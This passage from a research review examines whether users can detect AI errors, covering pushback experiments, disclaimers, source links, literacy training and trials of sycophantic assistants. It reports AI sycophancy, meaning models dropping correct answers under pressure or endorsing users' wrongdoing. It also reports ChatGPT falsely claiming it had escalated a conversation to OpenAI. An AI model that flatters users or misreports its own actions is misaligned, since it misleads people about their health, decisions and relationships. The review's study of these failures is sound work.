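This supports the idea behind asking for counterarguments, but few users would paste ten worked examples into a chat. The long prompt also let models reason, while the short instruction demanded a one-word answer. The extra reasoning may account for part of the gain. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that step-by-step reasoning alone made models less likely to choose a wrong option the user said they liked.

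Neither experiment tests what a user would do, which is to read an answer and then type "What are the best arguments against this?" The request should at least bring up considerations that the first answer left out. But an assistant will usually produce counterarguments whether or not the original view was sound, so getting them is little evidence of who is right. The user still has to judge how strong they are, which is easier for a dispute with a colleague than for a drug interaction.

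### Challenging the answer

Many people test a model's answer by objecting to it. This sometimes exposes a mistake, but it can also lead the model to change a correct answer.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions. Where another model had chosen a different answer, they presented that answer as the user's objection. The first model had been right in about half of these cases, and in the rest the objection contained the correct answer. For comparison, they also showed the first model both answers in a single message and asked which was more accurate, without presenting either as the user's view. The table gives averages across the eight models.

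| How the model met the other answer | Correct answers it abandoned | Wrong answers it corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request to assess the bare answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Formal request with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

In every condition, models gave up wrong answers more readily than correct ones, so a model's response to an objection gives some information about whether its answer was right. But most answers people challenge may be correct. Suppose 90% of the answers a user challenges are right, and the user always has the correct alternative when the assistant is wrong. At the rates in the table, asking "Are you sure?" and naming an alternative would lower the assistant's accuracy on those answers from 90% to about 58%. This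 challenge improves accuracy only if fewer than about 60% of the challenged answers were right to begin with.

When the assistant backs down in this example, the chance that its first answer was wrong rises only from 10% to about 14%. A user can reasonably treat the change as a reason to look up the answer, but not as a correction.

Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side comparison because it produced the largest net gain in accuracy, but that ranking depends on their using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If 90% of the answers were right, the side-by-side comparison would lower accuracy to about 68%. The formal request to assess a bare answer would lower it only to about 78%, because it changes fewer answers, right or wrong. The side-by-side comparison therefore suits users with good grounds for suspicion, while those with only a vague doubt would do better to check a source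 outside the conversation.

Models varied widely in how often they yielded when challenged. Asking "Are you sure?" and suggesting a wrong alternative made GPT-4.1 abandon 10% of its correct answers and Llama 3.3 70B abandon 89%. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, the objection "I don't think that's right" had little effect on o3-mini, while Llama 3.1 yielded most often. These are all older models, but the UNESCO and University College London tests found the same weakness in November 2026.

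An earlier, widely cited test at first seems more favourable to pushback. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, on mathematics and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58% of cases. About 44% of cases went from wrong to right and about 15% from right to wrong, so about three in four changes were improvements.

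Calling all of this sycophancy is questionable. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the label is applied both to a model that corrects a mistake after a valid challenge and to one that gives in to pressure. The high share of improvements also doesn't show that pushback is a good way for users to find errors. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the procedure, the rebuttal argued for the correct answer when the first answer was wrong, so a user who could write it would already know the answer.

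The style of the objection also mattered, with simple contradictions producing the most changes for the better and rebuttals with fabricated citations producing the most changes for the worse. A user who quotes a dubious web page to the assistant is doing something similar. Once a model had changed its answer in response to a rebuttal, it usually kept the new one through further rebuttals. Fanous and colleagues measured this persistence at 78.5%.

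Sustained argument seems to produce more sycophancy than a single objection. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models with a simulated user who either asked for their opinion or argued for one side over several turns. When asked directly, most models were sycophantic in 26 to 53% of cases. When the user argued, sycophancy became the most common behaviour in 11 of the 13 models, and six of those were sycophantic in 85 to 94% of cases. Someone who tests an idea by debating an assistant may think the idea has survived scrutiny when it has received very little.

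An assistant can also fail a challenge by standing by a false claim. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the transcripts of Allan Brooks, a user whose grandiose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month. When Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT promised to escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was telling the truth. It said yes, and added false details about an automatic internal alert. This was one exchange in an extreme case, but it shows why asking an assistant whether it is being honest is a poor test, since the answer comes from the same source as the claim.

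### Starting afresh

There is some evidence that the record of an old conversation does harm, as the advice to start a fresh one assumes. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users describe delusional beliefs to several models, mainly Claude Haiku 5.5. The models pushed back explicitly when told partway through to be honest, but they drifted back to affirming the story within a few turns of the user resuming it. When Luthra presented the same claims in isolation, the models criticised them correctly.

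Luthra's explanation is that a model builds on its own earlier agreement and one correction cannot outweigh it, but the experiment did not test this. If so, a fresh conversation should work better than asking for honesty in the old one. The test was small, and presenting a claim in isolation is not quite the same as having a user start again. The researcher could remove the claim's story and emotional weight, but a user who still believes the claim will probably bring some of both into the new chat.

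Starting a new chat loses much of its benefit if the first message includes the user's opinion. Fanous and colleagues also tested putting the user's rebuttal before the question, in a fresh message, before the model had given any answer. The models agreed with the user slightly more often than when the rebuttal came after their answer (62% of cases compared with 57%). On the mathematics problems, the share of answers that changed from right to wrong rose from 3.5% to 8.1%.

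Kim and Khashabi therefore advise users to start a new session and change the task by asking the assistant to evaluate competing answers. Their experiment tested the two changes together, so it cannot show how much the new session contributed. Users can easily make both changes. For example, a user who has argued with an assistant about a lease can open a new chat, paste in the clause and both readings of it, and ask which one the wording supports, without revealing which reading is their own. If the product remembers earlier conversations, the user may have to turn that feature off, because it could carry their opinion into the new chat.

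A fresh start also doesn't help users who see no reason to make one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) used a simulation to test whether knowing about the fault would protect users. The simulated user updated beliefs perfectly according to the rules of probability, but still became more and more confident of something false when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. Knowing that the chatbot was sycophantic made such spirals less common but did not end them. Making the chatbot more truthful was not enough either, since it could still mislead by choosing which true things to mention. Real people discount flattery less consistently than this ideal user, so awareness alone would probably protect them less.

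## Randomised trials of warnings and source links

A simulated user who knows about a chatbot's faults can still come to believe something false. Real users get a simpler warning, the notice in the chat window, which researchers can test by showing it to only some people.

### The standard notice

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other, and the student could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

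This null result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have cut the rate of switching to about 8% or raised it to about 32%. The students also took little of the advice, which left little for a warning to reduce. They moved 15% of the way towards their adviser on average, compared with 30% in earlier studies of advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already gave ChatGPT almost as little credibility as they could.

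The researchers deliberately made every case ambiguous, so a student who switched diagnoses was not necessarily making a mistake. The trial therefore measured whether the warning made students take less advice, but not whether it helped them reject bad advice. There is weak evidence that the warning made some students think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.

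### Less reliance or better reliance

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people in the United States. Each answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad.

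One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with coloured highlighting on the words where the model's confidence was lowest. A fourth saw the reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out the AI's recommendation.

Overreliance can fall simply because people take less advice of every kind, including correct advice. To check for this, Bo and colleagues counted right and wrong advice separately in cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The table applies their LSAT rates to 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice.

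| Form of the advice | Right advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 34 | 56 | 44 | 110 |
| With disclaimer | 71 | 29 | 44 | 56 | 127 |
| With highlighting | 52 | 48 | 38 | 62 | 114 |
| Without the conclusion | 58 | 42 | 37 | 63 | 121 |

With highlighting, participants accepted 18 fewer wrong answers but also 14 fewer right ones, so they relied on the AI less but were not much better at telling right advice from wrong. With the disclaimer, they accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Bo and colleagues scored each condition by dividing the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. The ratio was 1.17 for plain advice and 1.62 with the disclaimer, the only statistically significant improvement in the experiment.

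As assistants improve, it matters more when users reject correct advice. If 90 of every 100 disputed pieces of advice were correct, the same rates would give 64 good decisions with plain advice, about 70 with the disclaimer and 53 with highlighting.

The disclaimer's success should be treated with some caution. It was not repeated on the jar task, and with three interventions and two tasks, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if no intervention worked, assuming the comparisons were independent. On the LSAT task, no group's final accuracy differed significantly from that of the group given plain advice. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. It would have reached 62% if participants had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

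Participants were also told not to consult outside sources, so they could "verify" an answer only by thinking again. That may help more with a logic puzzle, where a second reading can expose a bad argument, than with estimating the number of beans in a jar. The prompt's wording may also have helped, because it told people what to do. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) preferred that kind of prompt to a vague notice about errors.

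In the jar task, withholding the conclusion reduced the share of participants who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%. Participants who weren't shown the conclusion also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as those given plain advice.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed rechecking. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than when they had judged it correctly.

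### Sources and explanations

Unlike a warning, a link to a source makes checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links on 308 American adults, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

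| What came with the answer | Participants accepting a right answer | Participants accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Wrong answers were more popular than right ones in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources improved reliance by making people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

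The improvement is modest, however. More than two thirds of participants still accepted a wrong answer that came with sources but no explanation. Assistants normally explain their answers, so the more realistic test is adding sources to an explanation, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points.

The best format also depends on how often the assistant is right. When half of Theta's answers were wrong, participants did best with sources alone, getting about 53% of questions right. If 90% of its answers had been right, the same rates would give them 69% with sources alone, 72% with an explanation alone and 74% with both. A developer of a fairly accurate assistant would therefore have good reason to keep the explanations, even though they make the remaining errors more persuasive.

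Explanations may help less in other settings. Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students*, describes a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior medical students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly help. These students were more easily swayed than those in Kıyak and colleagues' trial, so medical training alone does not make people resistant to bad advice.

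In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked in all four tasks that offered them. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links and 19.5% when no sources were offered.

Clicking the source links probably helped, but participants chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. They also spent about a minute longer on each question, and nearly two in three still gave the wrong answer.

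These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Their results give some support for this concern, because adding sources to wrong bare answers raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports that citations made people rate correct statements as more accurate. This helps when the statements are correct, but a user who treats any citation as proof will trust a bad one just as much.

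Contradictions within an answer can also make people more sceptical. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. Participants still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap.

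### Naming the weak spots

A developer can also make checking easier by telling users where to look. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of how an AI system tends to behave. They wanted the descriptions to be simple, to cover the most common or most serious behaviours, and to help users decide whether to rely on the system and how to override it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three areas of work.

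A warning such as "This assistant often gets notice periods wrong" would help a tenant far more than "AI can make mistakes", because the tenant would know to check that answer and could leave the others unchecked. But someone first has to find the pattern of errors. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on almost anything, and a new model may make different mistakes, so a list of known weaknesses would need constant testing to stay accurate. A developer that did this testing could also use the results to fix the model.

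Another option is to make the assistant's tone reflect its confidence. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how much people trusted its answers and how accurate those answers were. With this approach, the developer does most of the work, and users need only notice that some answers sound less certain than others.

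### Distrusting AI but believing the claim

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) measured general distrust of AI separately from resistance to a particular claim, in two experiments with 1,223 American adults. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A comparison group read something neutral. All of them then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated information in general.

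In the first experiment, some participants saw ChatGPT's own notice after the article. The notice had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how much the article influenced them. The data on influence were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. Other participants first read a 174-word passage on how AI tools pick up biases and make things up. They trusted AI less afterwards, but the article swayed them about as much as it swayed people who had read no warning.

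The second experiment used a longer warning. After the article, some participants also saw a short correction, with a summary of criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. The warning again lowered trust but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. The correction did reduce that influence, but the article's effect was no longer detectable only among people who received both the warning and the correction.

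The contrast between warning and correction is less sharp than it looks, because in the second experiment the warning's effect on influence was fairly close to significance (p = 0.071) and did not differ significantly from the correction's. A long, specific warning may therefore help a little. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* reports a more encouraging result, that brief explanations and reminders reduce the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But Spearing and colleagues' results suggest that a drop in credibility may not bring an equal drop in influence.

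Their measure of influence is also debatable, because someone can agree that lower taxes on companies benefit society, a contested opinion, without having been misled. A correction is hardly a user-side safeguard either, because someone other than the user has to know that the text is wrong. A developer that knew an answer was wrong could fix it directly.

### Whether disclaimers can backfire

Some critics worry that a disclaimer makes an assistant seem honest and therefore more believable. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026), an exploratory study, argues that it does. In the study, 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, rated short texts on finance, health and AI for trust and accuracy. The texts had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top.

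The evidence for the effect comes from written comments, such as one respondent's remark that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. The ratings do not support it. Todkar compares trust between subjects and between neutral and persuasive texts, but does not report whether people trusted a text more with a disclaimer than without one, the comparison needed to show the effect. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The highest average, for bold type, was 3.40 out of 5, and the disclaimer's placement made no significant difference. Participants who had seen no disclaimer still gave an average of 3.12, so the scale cannot reveal much about a disclaimer's influence.

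The idea remains plausible, but Bo and colleagues' trial is evidence against it. On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the only intervention under which people gained less confidence from following wrong advice than from following right advice.

Warnings might matter more for health advice. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 medical chatbot replies, seven of which had a disclaimer. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. But the survey was not a randomised trial. Every participant saw the same replies, the disclaimers differed in wording, and the replies that carried them also differed in accuracy and tone. Participants also reported only what they would do. The study therefore offers little evidence for or against disclaimers.

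### Literacy training

A lesson might do more than a one-sentence warning. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built an interactive tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and picking the replies that earn a higher reward. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money from them without giving a reason, or recommended a hotel.

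The tutorial lowered the chatbot's odds of persuading a participant by 42%. For example, a chatbot that would have persuaded half the participants without the tutorial would persuade about 37% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.34 to 0.99, so the true effect could be large or close to zero.

It is also unclear whether the tutorial improved people's judgement or only made them less compliant. The result pools all three situations, and refusing to give to a children's charity does not show that someone saw through a trick. Among participants who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no cause, which suggests some ability to tell the requests apart. But these groups were small and not randomised, since they included only people the chatbots had persuaded. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount after the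 tutorial as after the video, so a general loss of trust probably does not explain the difference.

A school study comes closer to measuring judgement. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in judging and revising prompts. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but the pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information.

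Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for pupils who had not. Both groups accepted complete prompts about equally often. This selectiveness is more useful than blanket caution, but the statistical test of whether the workshop affected incomplete prompts more than complete ones was inconclusive. After using an incomplete prompt, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

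The workshop study was not randomised either, since the school's timetable determined which classes attended. Of the 116 pupils analysed, 76 had attended and 40 had not. The analysis left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the test session, and if they were weaker or less interested, the workshop will look more effective than it was. The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, so the study cannot show whether training leads people to do that.

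Bad AI advice can still mislead doctors after longer training. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for a randomly chosen group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Since all the physicians had taken the programme, the trial cannot show whether they would have done worse without it.

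People who are already skeptical seem to cope better with wrong answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but more accurate when it was right. Training that only lowers trust would probably help people when the chatbot is wrong and hurt them when it is right, so a good course has to teach people to tell right answers from wrong ones.

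### Ten minutes with a warning

Half the participants in Bo and colleagues' trial finished within ten minutes, and Spearing and colleagues' experiments took eight to ten, whereas an assistant's regular users see the same notice for months. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect as people learn to ignore it, and suggest that it may work best for new or occasional users. On the other hand, these participants had very little at stake. Bo and colleagues paid a bonus of at most 26 cents for correct answers, and someone deciding about their own lease or medicine might take a warning more seriously.

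The trials also exposed people to far more errors than a good assistant makes. Half the advice was wrong in both Bo and colleagues' LSAT task and Kim and colleagues' experiment. When almost every answer users check is right, they can start to think checking is pointless, and none of these trials lasted long enough to measure that effect.

Most of these trials also recorded only people's final answers, not how they reached them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the steps in between. They planted plausible falsehoods in an assistant's replies while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise the results, the people who relied on the assistant least read the task carefully and moved through the text in detail, while those who relied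 on it most skipped that reading and often copied whole paragraphs. Some people hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it anyway, even though they had the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to create.

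## Experiments on whether people notice a misleading assistant

Much of the advice to users depends on their suspecting a problem. They are advised to look up an answer if it seems wrong, or to ask for counterarguments if the assistant seems too agreeable. Even a good check doesn't help someone who suspects nothing. Four experiments help to show whether people become suspicious when they should.

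### Agreement about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models take the user's side. The models, listed in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, included GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old. Among replies that took a clear position, the team measured the share that explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

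On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often on average. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. It included only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, seems to average these two gaps. If so, it must mean percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero. Models also endorsed 47% of a third set of statements, which described potentially harmful acts such as faking a supervisor's signature.

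Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum, as the person readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and other participants' actions as the opposite.

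After the live chats, participants with the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where these ratings were 62% and 43% higher and willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

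The experiments had no neutral adviser, so part of each gap may exist because the disapproving replies made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues say they tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the participants who grew surer of themselves may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people were misled, because outside readers had already judged the person each participant was playing to be in the wrong.

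### Preference for the agreeable adviser

When asked what they want from AI, people often name truthfulness, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), but they may prefer something else when they use it. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. The alternative was an adviser that condemned their behaviour, so these results don't show that they would also prefer flattery to a tactful, balanced answer.

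In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who believed it came from an AI trusted the reply less and thought it was worse, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Spearing and colleagues' warnings also lowered trust in AI without clearly reducing the influence of what it wrote.

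The evidence that participants failed to notice the sycophancy is weaker than some accounts suggest. *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, Stanford's news article on the study, reports that participants found both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. According to the preprint, this result comes from using GPT-4o to search participants' written reflections for remarks that the AI was objective or unbiased, not from ratings. Such remarks appeared in 7% of reflections on the sycophantic model and 8% of those on the other, which was not a statistically significant difference. More than nine in ten participants didn't raise the subject, and Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory. It shows that some people mistook agreement for fairness, but it doesn't establish how many did.

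The mistake is easy to make because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked if they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship apart from money. A reader looking for gushing praise would not find it in this reply. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

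### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

A task with a measurable result gives a clearer test of whether people notice. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. One program predicted people's incomes and the other predicted the quality of wine. The students had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and used a different chatbot each time, both based on GPT-4.1. Unseen by the students, another model worked out what the student misunderstood and passed this to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to go along with the student's ideas, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the student.

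With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the improvement possible from fixing every planted error. With the sycophantic one they achieved 4.8%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates and relied on both about equally, so the difference came mainly from the quality of the advice. They over-relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one.

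When the researchers later asked what differences they had noticed, only seven of the 24 students described anything related to sycophancy. Five noticed a difference but attributed it to other things, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and twelve noticed none. Twelve of the 24 already knew about the fault, describing everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers to keep agreeing with them, but only four of those twelve recognised sycophancy in the experiment.

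The students noticed some signs of the problem. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternatives and believed their program had improved more with it. But they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and some blamed themselves for the difference in improvement. One thought the work with the sycophantic chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

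Two of the seven students who recognised the fault afterwards had still relied on the sycophantic chatbot's bad advice at the time. One of them spent several turns trying to get irrelevant code to run, and later explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot". Another student did not believe the corrective chatbot when it rightly warned that the program was overfitting, meaning that it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The student ignored the suggested fix and gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability.

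The rate of seven in 24 does not apply to the public. The students all came from one university, and the researchers had made one chatbot unusually agreeable. Nobody was told to look for differences, but the students could compare two assistants, which most people never do, and they could see from a performance score how well their program was working. Someone asking about a quarrel with a sister has no second assistant to compare and no score to check.

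People can also grow more confident while an assistant misleads them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with help from a standard GPT model. Their confidence rose over three rounds, but people who instead saw random examples of the rule discovered it nearly five times as often. The rule was that the numbers were even. Suppose someone guesses that each number is two more than the last, and the assistant offers 8, 10 and 12. The example follows the real rule and also fits the guess, so a user who checks it will find nothing wrong and will still have the wrong rule.

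### How medical conversations break down

A user can also miss a correct answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK using ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

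When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models' answers included at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. They did significantly worse than the control group, which had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, although the paper's abstract describes them as doing no better. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action, which was only 43% of the time overall.

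The table follows the relevant conditions from the model to the user's final answer.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

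Some of the loss occurred because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could suggest. A doctor would have asked about the missing symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases.

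The other large loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Participants left about half or more of these conditions out of their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

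Some errors were plain to see, such as when one model recommended both a partial US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation. Others were visible only to someone who could compare conversations. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

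A few participants did better. Some steered the conversation away from the model's mistakes, and one appears to have held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it later. But two others seem to have trusted the model because it came across as human, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms might take more care, or be too frightened to. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August 2026, still relies on this trial for evidence about members of the public. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with AI models playing patients, the models named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A test without human users could therefore easily miss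 the problem.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. In borderline cases, it tended to recommend less urgent care when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. The test used written cases, so it doesn't show whether users would notice these errors.

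### Following advice without a reason to doubt it

People often act on advice from AI assistants. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

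Participants were not much more selective when the stakes were higher. The researchers used AI models to grade the advice by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was, and participants followed more than 60% of even the high-stakes advice. They were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. This is some evidence against the idea that an unexpected answer will make people stop and check, although participants may have followed surprising advice because they had not already tried it.

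Following the advice had no measurable benefit over an ordinary chat. People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups did not differ in well-being. However, well-being is a limited measure of advice, because a sensible decision to leave a job can make someone miserable for the next three weeks.

The high rate at which participants followed the advice does not prove overreliance. A filter removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, and even without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received one. If most of the advice was sound, following it was reasonable, and people with serious problems had good reason to act. Luettgau and colleagues relied on people's own reports, did not ask whether they had checked anything first, and did not vary the quality of the advice.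 Their trial shows how much influence an assistant has, but not whether people would have rejected bad advice.

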